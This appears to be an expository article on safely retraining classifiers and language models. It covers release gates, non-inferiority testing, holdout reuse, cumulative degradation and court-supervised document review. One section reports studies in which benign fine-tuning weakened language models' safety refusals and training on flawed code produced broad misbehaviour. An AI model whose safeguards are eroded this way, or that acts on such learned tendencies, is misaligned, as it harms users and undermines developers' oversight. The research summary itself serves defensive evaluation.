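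Retraining on only the latest batch was no better than leaving the model alone. Retraining on a random sample of the same size from all the earlier batches worked almost as well as using the full record. A factory short of storage should therefore probably keep a mixture of old and new photographs, even though the newest ones look most relevant. Adam and colleagues also found the latest batch to be the worst choice, but in their simulations the cause was contaminated labels.

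Between 0% and 7% of predictions changed from one retraining to the next. These changes went in both directions, so negative flips were rarer than that. But pairs of models that performed almost equally well disagreed on about 20% to 32% of cases. Siddappa and colleagues cite a related finding that retraining a deep network on identical data changed predictions for individual patients but not the AUC.

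The results on fairness are less clear. Bilionis and colleagues write that training on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures support this for age, where the sensitivity gap was 17 percentage points, compared with 12 when they trained on all earlier data. For sex, the gap narrowed from 16 points to 13. Predictions were unstable more often for older children than for younger ones (4.2% versus 1.3%), and more often for children from lower-income households (5.4% versus 3.6%). On a second measure of instability, the paper's text gives an average of 31.9% of patients, but its table by group gives only 9% to 17%.

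An AUC of 0.65 is also low for clinical use, and a stronger model might be more stable. The comparison between retraining methods is more useful to an operator than any individual rate.

### Explaining what changed

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a model and gets one diagnosis. After the model is updated, another patient with the same symptoms gets a different one. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the two versions differ.

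Hatherley argues that the doctor can't just trust the newer version, because an update that is better on average may be worse for this patient. Without knowing why the answer changed, the doctor can't tell whether the update is better or worse here. The doctor may defer to the new version merely because it is new, and may take longer to learn when to rely on it. The usual explanation tools don't show why the answer changed, because they describe only the current version.

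One objection is that human experts change their advice too, often without saying why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change and that a model can affect far more decisions.

The evidence on negative flips supports the premise that a better model can give a worse answer in a particular case. The claim that the missing explanation causes harm has less support. Hatherley relies on Bansal and colleagues, but no group in their game received an explanation of what had changed in Marvin. The experiment shows that unfamiliar errors hurt performance and that people can adapt by watching the results, but not whether an explanation would have helped them adapt faster.

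Hatherley concludes that the best option in high-stakes work may often be a model simple enough for people to understand, which could eliminate update opacity. The study by Siddappa and colleagues offers a test of this, because its main models were linear and anyone could read the weights. The weight on age, for instance, fell from 0.55 to 0.41. But a nurse could not have learned from that number alone that untested patients were disappearing from the list. The researchers discovered this by counting those patients.

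To find the cause, the researchers trained several variants of the update, some with the laboratory values and some with only a marker for whether a patient had any. Most of the loss came from the marker for hospital admissions, but from the laboratory values for a different outcome, intensive care or death. A simple model may make a problem easier to investigate, but only after someone notices it.

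An inspector often needs no explanation when the old and new models disagree about a part, because the inspector can look at the part. Hatherley's argument is stronger when nobody can check the answer at the time, as with a forecast, or with sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) put more weight on telling people about changes that affect their work. They argue that reporting every change would overload users, so they propose reporting only changes above a set threshold. For the inspector, a useful notice might be that the new model misses one dent in five, while the old one missed one in fifty. To write that notice, someone would have to measure the miss rate for dents separately, and an operator working alone may not think to do so.

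### Side effects of fine-tuning a language model

The factory's classifier does one job, so a thorough test of that job covers most of what an update can damage. A language model does thousands of jobs, and an operator usually tests only one. Fine-tuning on contract summaries changes weights the model also uses to recall facts, follow other instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Those abilities can weaken without raising the training penalty, which covers only the summaries. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, but here the model may lose an ability the operator never thought to test.

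In a well-known example, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safeguards that a developer had trained into a model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their paper and later ones as evidence that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage those safeguards. Screening the examples for harmful content does not prevent this, because they contain none.

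*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports similar losses in two small models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, sentiment classification and code. It treats the losses as forgetting and tests continual learning methods for reducing them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews further evidence that harmless data meant to adapt a model to a particular field can cause such losses.

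In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models only on code with security flaws, and the models then also misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with code. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this well, because the models seem to have picked up a general tendency from the examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a comparable problem in models that handle both images and text, where further training on harmless examples repaired only part of the damage.

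An operator is unlikely to collect bad examples on purpose, but a folder of old work may contain some. Betley's result is a reason to test a tuned model on questions unlike the training examples, though it doesn't show that a few careless documents would have a broad effect.

Fine-tuning on ordinary professional data has had mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and the effect on MedGemma depended on model size. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying with requests, which may weaken its refusals.

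Success on the tuned task doesn't show that a model has kept its other abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found forgetting even when legal and medical training was largely successful, and describes it as "not merely a symptom of failed post-training". But *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) found almost no loss after fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on contracts. Its average score on a small set of legal tasks was 91.90% before training, and 91.71% or 90.86% afterwards, depending on the training data. However, those tasks also involved understanding contracts, so scores on them were less likely to fall than scores on unrelated tasks. An average can also stay steady when the updated model gets some questions wrong that it previously answered correctly, which are called negative flips.

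Evidence on everyday business documents is scarcer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns of similar risks in medicine, law and finance, and distinguishes new facts that a model fails to learn from facts it got right before training and gets wrong afterward. The legal analyst would probably notice if her agent hadn't learned the house style, since that was her reason for tuning it. If the training had made it less accurate about a statute that none of her examples mentioned, she might find out only after someone had relied on a wrong answer.

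## Tests an update must pass before release

The legal analyst might have found the wrong answer about the statute before anyone relied on it if her tool had required her to test the model on questions outside her examples. A validation gate is a test that an update must pass before it replaces the model in use. Software companies routinely run automatic tests on every change to a program, but a practitioner quoted in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) says that best practices are less well defined for machine learning. Testing a model is difficult partly because even a good one makes mistakes, so the test has to use a sample to estimate whether the new model makes more mistakes, or worse ones, than the old model.

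### A gate for the factory

In the factory, a gate could work as follows:

1. The inspector finishes retraining and hands over the result, called the candidate. Nobody changes it after that.
2. The software keeps an exact copy of the model in use as the reference.
3. Both models score the same fixed test set of labelled photographs, which the inspector has not used to train or adjust the candidate.
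4. The software calculates sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for both models, overall and separately for each kind of defect and each supplier.
5. It compares every loss with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss at which the gate still lets an update pass. The factory sets the margins before anyone sees the results.
6. If the candidate fails on any measure, the old model stays in use. The inspector can try again, but needs new test photographs unless the factory planned the test set for several attempts.
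7. If the candidate passes, it runs beside the old model for several days while the factory still acts on the old model's decisions.
8. If the trial goes well, the candidate takes over, first on one production line and then on the others.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) set out a procedure much like the first six steps. They also want a record of each attempt, including failures.

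Statistics can't set the margin, because it depends on a judgement about how serious the extra missed defects would be. In this factory, losing five percentage points of sensitivity means missing ten more defects a day. The separate figures in step 4 matter because an overall figure can hide a large loss on one type of defect. If 50 of the 200 daily defects are dents, a candidate could miss ten more dents a day, a fifth of all dents, while its overall sensitivity fell by only five points.

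### What counts as passing

Suppose the test set contains 400 defects. The candidate misses 24 that the old model caught and catches 12 that the old model missed, so sensitivity falls by 3 points. Another 400 defects would give a slightly different result. With *n* defects, *b* of them lost and *c* gained, the usual size of such chance differences, called the standard error, is:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

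Here it is about 1.5 points. Allowing 1.645 standard errors in each direction, which covers the truth about 90% of the time, the real loss is between 0.5 and 5.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, the decision depends on the rule:

| Rule | The candidate passes if | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | the measured loss (3 points) is within the margin | Release |
| No detected harm | the smallest plausible loss (0.5 points) is within the margin | Release |
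| Non-inferiority | the largest plausible loss (5.5 points) is within the margin | Keep the old model |

With 800 defects and the same proportions, the largest plausible loss would be 4.7 points and the candidate would pass all three.

A smaller test set makes a significant drop harder to find, so "we found no significant drop" is less reassuring than it sounds. If the update described earlier, which doubled the missed defects from 20 to 40 a day, were tested on only 50 defects, it would pass the no-detected-harm rule roughly four times in five. It would pass the non-inferiority rule, with a 5-point margin, about once in a hundred.

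Zhang and colleagues simulated the same problem with 32 subgroups and 512 examples from each. The candidate improved performance on 31 subgroups and exceeded the permitted loss on the other. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, the measured-loss rule in 41% and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. With a single subgroup, the no-detected-harm rule released the candidate in 93% of trials. The rate rose with the number of subgroups because the rule required stronger evidence of harm in each one to limit false alarms. Many of these releases would have done little damage, since the candidate exceeded the limit by only a tenth, but a rule that almost always approves such a model offers no protection against it.

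The non-inferiority rule also blocks good updates when there is little test data. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small models that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points. Every candidate failed, including some that were slightly more accurate on average than the old model. Rejecting a good update is usually safer than releasing a bad one. But keeping the old model is also risky if a new supplier has already made it unreliable, and the factory may then have to recheck more parts by hand until it has enough test photographs.

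### How many defects the test needs

The number of defects needed to measure a sensitivity *p* to within *d*, with 95% confidence, is:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 2 points, that is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 865 defects. Since 2% of parts are defective, the factory would have to draw some 43,000 parts at random to find them:

| Labelled defects | Parts drawn at random | Uncertainty in a sensitivity of 90% |
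|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | about 13 points either way |
| 100 | 5,000 | about 6 points |
| 217 | 10,850 | 4 points |
| 865 | 43,250 | 2 points |

If an inspector needs a minute for each part, the parts in the last row take about 720 hours to inspect. The false-alarm rate takes much less work to measure because sound parts are plentiful. About 4,500 of them are enough to measure a rate of 3% to within half a percentage point.

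The test set needs defects from a random check of passed parts as well as the 180 that the recheck station confirms each day. If it held only the recheck station's defects, the old model would score 100% and no candidate could do better.

Comparing two models on the same photographs requires fewer defects than testing each on a separate set. Suppose that among 200 defects, the candidate misses six that the current model caught, and catches four that the current model missed. Sensitivity then falls by 1 percentage point, give or take 3. If the factory had tested each model on its own set of 200 defects, the uncertainty would be about 6 points. The advantage shrinks as the two models disagree on more defects.

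### Twenty tries at the same test

If a release test passes 5% of useless updates, an inspector who submits 20 useless updates has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. Results for real updates tested on the same photographs are not independent, so the true figure would differ. An inspector who retrains once a week would make 20 attempts in less than five months.

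If the inspector chose all 20 updates in advance, the gate could limit each one's chance of passing by luck to 0.25%, which would keep the total chance below 5%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, a gate without this correction released one of them in 97.5% of trials, and a gate with it did so in 3.0%.

The most natural rule is to accept any update that scores better than the old model on the validation data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this rule fails on real and artificial data sets. In each trial, the software picked the candidate that scored best on the validation data, then tested it on new data held back from the start. Depending on the collection of data sets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on the new data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had gained half a point or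 less on the validation data, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points. These shares include ties with the old model, so not all of these updates did harm.

Sunaryono's test splits the validation data into three parts. It uses two parts to choose an update and the third to evaluate it, then repeats this with the parts in different roles. An update passes only if its lowest plausible gain exceeds a set minimum. No more than 1.7% of accepted updates were false improvements. The method needs no new labels, which would suit a factory with few known defects. However, it requires a gain, so it would reject an update that adds a new product and leaves performance elsewhere unchanged.

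### Limiting what the operator learns from the test

In practice, inspectors choose each update after seeing the last one's score, and they learn a little from each score about the particular photographs in the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how misleading this can become in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. They then picked 500 features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from those features was over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

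The proposed remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, and the analyst can use the held-out data only through it. Thresholdout compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two differ by more than a threshold (4 points in the experiment), it shows the held-out score with random noise added. Otherwise, it shows only the training score. Each held-out score it shows uses up part of a budget, and when the budget is gone, the analyst needs a new held-out set. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

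A simpler method comes from machine-learning contests, in which teams submit answers again and again to climb a public ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed showing a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by a set step. If *S* is the new model's score, *R* the score currently on display and η the step, the display becomes:

$$R_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}S\text{, rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if } S>R+\eta\\ R & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

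Suppose the step is one point, the display shows 90%, and five updates score 90.4%, 89.7%, 90.8%, 91.3% and 91.6%. The inspector sees 90%, 90%, 90%, 91% and 91%. The display hides small differences that may be due to chance, so the inspector can't base later decisions on them. Blum and Hardt proved that with *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error of the displayed best score grows no faster than about (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary ranking that shows every score, the error can grow with the square root of *k*.

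To test this, they submitted random answers, kept those that scored above half, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary ranking with 4,000 test labels, the combination appeared much better than chance, though it did no better than chance on new data. The Ladder showed only a small false gain. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this second test shows only that the Ladder does not harm a ranking that is already reliable.

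*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) states that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a factory with inspectors on three shifts should probably give them one shared score display. The factory would still need a non-inferiority test, because an update meant to keep up with shinier parts may be worth releasing even if it does not beat the old score.

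### Counting the labels in advance

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that calculates how many labelled examples a release test needs. The user writes a condition, for example that the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one, and states how many updates the test set should last for. The system returns "pass" or "fail" for each update and raises an alarm when the test set is used up. The old test examples can then be used for training. The researchers found that even experienced engineers at large technology companies sometimes did not know how to build a suitable test set, so an operator should not be expected to do the calculation alone.

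For 32 updates and a 99.99% chance that every decision is right, measuring a model's accuracy takes this many labels:

| Permitted error in accuracy | Developer never sees the results | Developer sees "pass" or "fail" each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| 2.5 points | 10,141 | 25,113 |
| 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |

The last column is larger because each result can influence the next update. After *H* updates there are 2^*H* possible sequences of passes and failures, and the test has to be reliable for all of them. With permitted error ε and a chance δ of a wrong decision, the number of labels is:

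$$n=\frac{H\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Renggli and colleagues also offer a compromise. The system reports every failure but requires a new test set as soon as an update passes, and the lower figures in the table then apply. This would suit the factory, where an inspector needs to know that an update failed and should rarely have more than one pass in a month.

If the developer sees the test results, comparing a new model with an old one to within one percentage point would take 641,684 labels by the basic method. The number falls to about 67,000 if the two models differ on no more than 10% of cases, and people need to label only the cases on which they differ. That is about 2,188 labels for each update, or three hours' work at five seconds a label.

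These figures are for accuracy, which can rise while the number of missed defects doubles. To test sensitivity with 6,279 labels, the factory would need that many defective parts, and finding them by random sampling would mean inspecting a month's entire production.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed procedures for the smaller test sets common in medicine. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software. They point out that methods such as Thresholdout need immense data sets before their guarantees apply, and that the usual correction for pass-or-fail results is too strict. For 20 updates, that correction would divide a 5% error allowance among more than a million possible tests, leaving each an allowance of about 1 in 21 million. Their procedures pass the allowance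 of each successful update on to later ones, and account for the fact that successive versions of a model usually resemble each other. In their experiments, the procedures approved substantially more good updates while still limiting bad ones.

### Small permitted losses that add up

A model can get worse over several updates even if every release decision is correct, because each update may lose as much performance as the test allows relative to the previous version. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard one becomes the standard for the next trial, where a slightly worse drug may be accepted again.

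Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same could happen to medical software, after the FDA had proposed letting manufacturers make updates under a plan approved in advance. Their models had two measures, sensitivity and specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate). An update is acceptable if it loses no more than the margin on either measure and improves on at least one. In symbols, a new model *f*′ with scores *m*ₖ is acceptable by comparison with *f* if:

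$$m_k(f')\ge m_k(f)-\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad m_k(f')>m_k(f)\ \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose the factory uses this rule with a margin of 5 points. The first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity. The second does the reverse, and later updates continue to alternate. Every update is acceptable by comparison with the one before:

| Version | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
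|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 3% |
| Update 1 | 87.5% | 1.75% |
| Update 2 | 88.75% | 4.25% |
| Update 10 | 83.75% | 9.25% |
| Update 20 | 77.5% | 15.5% |

After 20 updates, both measures are 12.5 points worse, so the factory misses 45 defects a day instead of 20 and rechecks about 1,500 sound parts instead of 294.

Comparing each update with every version approved so far would block the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. Under this rule, no approved update can score more than 5 points below the best approved version on either measure. This limit holds only if the test results are right, so Feng and colleagues designed two policies that also limit the number of wrong approvals.

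One approval policy, BAC ("bad approval count"), keeps the expected number of bad approvals below a set limit. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. BAC compares each candidate with the approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. Each candidate's tests use up part of an error allowance, which becomes available again some rounds later. Another policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), works similarly but adds to the allowance whenever a model proves better than the previous benchmark. It permits an occasional bad approval if the model is improving overall.

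They compared these with simpler policies in simulations with a 5-point margin, running each 50 times. In one, the updates alternated as in the table above. In another, they improved for 15 rounds and then got worse and better in turn, ten rounds at a time. The final sensitivity was:

| Policy | Compares an update with | Gradual decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | nothing (no updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
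| Blind | nothing (approves all) | not run | 71.1% |
| Reset | the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | all approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Most people would use Reset by default, but it allowed the gradual decline. The loss was smaller than in the worked example because only about nine updates passed Reset in 200 rounds. Baseline prevented that decline, but it let a model that had improved on a poor original lose much of the gain, because it still compared updates only with that original.

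The stricter policies were slower to approve good updates. When the simulated developer retrained a model on steadily growing data, all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under BAC and BABR, 84.0% under Reset and 92.2% under Blind, which approves every update. When every update was a large improvement, the averages were closer, at about 75% for BAC and 79% for Blind. Approving everything works best if every update is good, but an operator can't know that beforehand.

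Both strict policies assume that a version that is better today will still be better next month. Feng and colleagues simulated populations that changed over time. As long as the changes didn't affect which updates were acceptable, BAC made almost no bad approvals. When an update that was worse on average could look better for a while, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. A factory that receives matt parts one month and shiny ones the next could have this problem. Including test photographs from every supplier and reporting each supplier's results separately would make the comparison depend less on which parts had arrived recently. Feng and colleagues also suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

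Every round in these simulations supplied at least 200 new labelled cases, though the paper's settings are less clear for the simulation with growing training data. In the factory, 200 random parts contain about four defects. That doesn't change the arithmetic of bio-creep, but the factory would need far more parts to run BAC as reliably.

### Running both models on live parts

A fixed test set gradually stops resembling production, so the shadow trial in step 7 tests the candidate on live parts.

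As in the search for negative flips, people need to label only the parts on which the old and new models disagree. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, based a test on this and tried it on 785 pairs of models, using replayed data. In the trials that needed labels, a median of 327 was enough for a decision, compared with 2,906 when people labelled cases at random. For 56% of the harmless updates, the models disagreed so seldom that the test could approve them without any labels.

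That last option would be dangerous in the factory if the test used accuracy. The old model and the update that doubled the missed defects disagree on 236 parts a day, or 2.4%, so their accuracy can't differ by more than 2.4 points. A test that tolerated a loss of 2.5 points would approve the update without anyone looking at any parts. The factory should instead use a penalty that counts a missed defect as, say, 50 false alarms, which also works with this test.

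If the inspector does label the 236 parts, one day is enough to expose the problem, because the net loss of 20 defects has an uncertainty of about 12 either way. Smaller differences need a longer trial, and an inspector who checks the result every morning and stops when it looks good is again taking many tries at the same test. Balachandran's method allows for this by using limits that remain valid whenever the user stops. It doesn't cover free-form text graded by a person or another model, so it wouldn't work for the analyst's contract summaries.

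The factory could also keep both models running for a while after the release and recheck any part that either one flags. In this example, it would recheck 484 parts a day, ten more than with the old model alone, and would catch 190 of the 200 defects, compared with 160 for the candidate alone.

### Mistakes in the test set

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations and replayed data, in which the correct labels are known. Real cases are rare, even among manufacturers' updates. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) identified only six FDA-approved AI devices whose makers had retrained the model.

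Some companies now divide the work between operators and engineers. *Let Domain Experts Build the Agents* (Lorica, 2026) presents an account by two engineers at Lyft, a ride-hailing company, of a platform on which non-technical experts build customer-service agents while engineers supply the safeguards and evaluation tools. One of the engineers, Akshay Sharma, names shorter development time as one of the biggest benefits. They are describing a platform they built themselves, and building an agent differs from retraining a classifier, but the division of work would suit the factory too. Renggli and colleagues likewise distinguish between the team that supplies the test set and the team that submits models.

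Separating the roles does little good if the test still contains the operator's mistake. This can happen in Copilot Tuning, where the rubric comes from the operator's description and examples. Suppose the inspector who came to accept short scratches labels the test set, and another inspector trains a candidate that catches 54 of the 60 short scratches a day instead of six. The extra 48 would count as false alarms because the test set labels short scratches as acceptable. Measured sensitivity would stay at 90% and the false-alarm rate would rise from 3.0% to 3.5%, so the rule of Feng and colleagues would reject the candidate for improving on neither measure. Adding more photographs labelled the same way would make the test reject it more reliably.

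A fixed set of reference items would reveal the shift, and a leak test could show whether the scratches cause leaks. To leak-test parts from the test set, the factory has to keep the parts as well as the photographs.

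## Court-supervised document review, where lawyers retrain the classifier

In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong interest in disputing the labels that train the classifier, whereas nobody in the factory has a strong interest in disputing the inspector's. Before an American civil case comes to trial, each party has to hand over documents the other has requested, which may be scattered among a million emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark documents as relevant or not, and a classifier learns from their marks and chooses what they read next. If the opponent suspects that the lawyers are marking too few documents as relevant, a judge can investigate and order them to retrain the classifier.

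Lawyers have been retraining document-review classifiers under court supervision for years. Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, gave the practice its first judicial approval in 2012 (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). PLC Magazine (2026) describes it as almost routine in large English cases, and the rules of England's business courts require parties to consider such technology when they have more than 50,000 documents.

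Lawyers rarely retrain the classifier alone. Most reviews run on commercial software whose users can't change how it chooses documents (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*). Consultants often help. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes two reviews in a large Irish case, and three of the five researchers worked in an information-retrieval group at the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Success in court therefore shows what lawyers can do with specialist help. A nurse using a no-code tool supplies the same kind of labels but may have nobody to work out how many cases to sample or when to stop.

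### Reading the likeliest documents first

A common method is continuous active learning. A lawyer starts with a keyword search and marks some of the results. The software trains a classifier on those marks, scores every unread document, and shows the reviewers the highest-scoring ones. They mark these, the software retrains, and the cycle continues until new batches contain so few relevant documents that more reading isn't worth the cost.

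Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared this method with two others on eight review tasks. Four came from a public research competition and four from real legal matters. One of the other methods trained the classifier on the documents it was least certain about, and the other trained it on random documents. Both then stopped training and had reviewers read the documents that the finished classifier ranked highest. The last three columns show how many documents people would have had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones:

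| Request | Documents | Relevant | Continuous | Least certain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay deals | 723,537 | 2,454 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Accounting standard | 723,537 | 9,514 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 723,537 | 1,826 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Football | 723,537 | 8,850 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Regulator A | 1,118,116 | 4,001 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
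| Regulator B | 409,277 | 6,236 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Subpoena C | 293,549 | 1,170 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Regulator D | 405,796 | 15,926 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

The "least certain" and "random" columns assume that training stopped at the best possible moment, which nobody could have known at the time. For the prepay deals, the total with training on uncertain documents was 7,000 if training stopped after 5,000 documents, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000.

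Random training did badly partly because relevant documents were so rare. It can also miss a whole type of document. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails but would have a 37% chance of including no relevant spreadsheets. The classifier might then learn to ignore spreadsheets.

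The experiment used labels from earlier reviews in place of live reviewers, so a document always got the same answer. In the four legal matters, it also counted anything the original review had missed as irrelevant, which may favour methods that search in a similar way to that review. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) found that the popular strategy identified useful training documents quickly but became less effective as the review went on.

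Continuous active learning may not be the best way to train a factory's model, even if it is the best way to search a collection. In a document review, each classifier only has to select the next batch before it is replaced, and a person normally reads any document that goes to the opposing party. The factory's classifier has to judge future parts, most of which nobody will inspect. Cormack and Grossman noticed informally that choosing uncertain cases for training worked better when training ended long before the review did, which is closer to the factory's situation.

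### Junior reviewers and senior experts

Reviewers often disagree about the relevance marks that this process depends on. In Barnett and Godjevac (2011), seven teams reviewed the same 28,000 documents. They all agreed that 9% were relevant and 34% were irrelevant, but disagreed on the other 57%.

Researchers in this field often measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. Overlap ignores the many documents that both reject. The two inspectors who agreed on 80 of 100 borderline parts both called 20 defective and disagreed on another 20, so their overlap is 20/40, or 0.5.

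*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that professional reviewers in earlier studies did worse than that, with overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35. When an archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between the two sets of answers was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the question.

Cormack and Grossman also reanalysed a study by the law firm Redgrave, in which contract lawyers marked 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An independent expert judged a random 1,000 of these and called 73 relevant. The contract lawyers had rejected about 25 of the 73 and accepted about 76 others that the expert rejected. Of the documents that either the lawyers or the expert called relevant, both agreed on 32%.

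*Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (Webber and Pickens, 2013) compared classifiers trained by the person whose view of relevance counted with classifiers trained by other people. Other people's labels led to significantly worse yes-or-no decisions but harmed the ranking less. To find as many relevant documents, a reader would have had to read 25% more of the ranked list on average, for instance 12,500 documents instead of 10,000. The extra reading may cost a law firm less than having a senior lawyer train the classifier. The factory's system makes yes-or-no decisions, so the wrong person's labels could do more harm there.

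Webber and Pickens's result concerns who sets the standard, which may matter more than the reviewer's seniority. *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects* examined classifiers for documents that lawyers may withhold as confidential. Expert and non-expert labels on a specially selected set of documents were about equally useful for training, and labels on an unbiased set gave better results than either group's labels on the selected set.

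In the Redgrave data, Cormack and Grossman trained a classifier on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels. Its overlap with the expert was 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the contract lawyers. The expert's sample contained so few relevant documents that the difference could be due to chance, but the result fits the earlier evidence that scattered labelling mistakes partly cancel out in training.

### Estimating what the review missed

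When the reviewers stop, they usually leave most of the collection unread. In an elusion test, a lawyer reads a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate. The lawyer can then estimate recall (also called sensitivity), the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

Suppose a review found 45,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000, and that a sample of 3,000 discarded documents contains 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 0.5%, and:

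$$\text{missed}\approx 900{,}000\times\frac{15}{3{,}000}=4{,}500,\qquad \text{recall}\approx\frac{45{,}000}{45{,}000+4{,}500}\approx 91\%$$

Another sample could easily have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. With 95% confidence, the review missed between about 2,500 and 7,400 relevant documents, so recall lies between about 86% and 95%. This range holds only if all 45,000 documents are truly relevant and the lawyer who read the sample made no mistakes.

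A review can have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall. *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that the two sides in the 2026 case *James v. Cerebras* agreed on an elusion limit of 3%. In the example above, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and a recall of 62.5%. In seven of the eight collections in the 2014 experiment, less than 3% of the documents were relevant, so a review could have met that limit without finding any of them. The limit would be just as useless in the factory, where a model that passes every part has an elusion rate of 2%.

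### The blind check in the Broiler Chicken case

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires a more thorough test. Each party in the case, which concerns chickens raised for meat, must check its finished review on 3,000 random documents. Maura Grossman, Cormack's co-author, signed the order as special master, an expert a court appoints to oversee part of a case.

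The order fixes how many documents to draw from each of three groups. The other numbers here are invented:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 50,000 | 500 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the software, unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,500 |

Recall is then 45,000 out of 51,500, or 87%. An elusion test on the unread documents alone would have given 91%, because it would have missed the 2,000 relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected.

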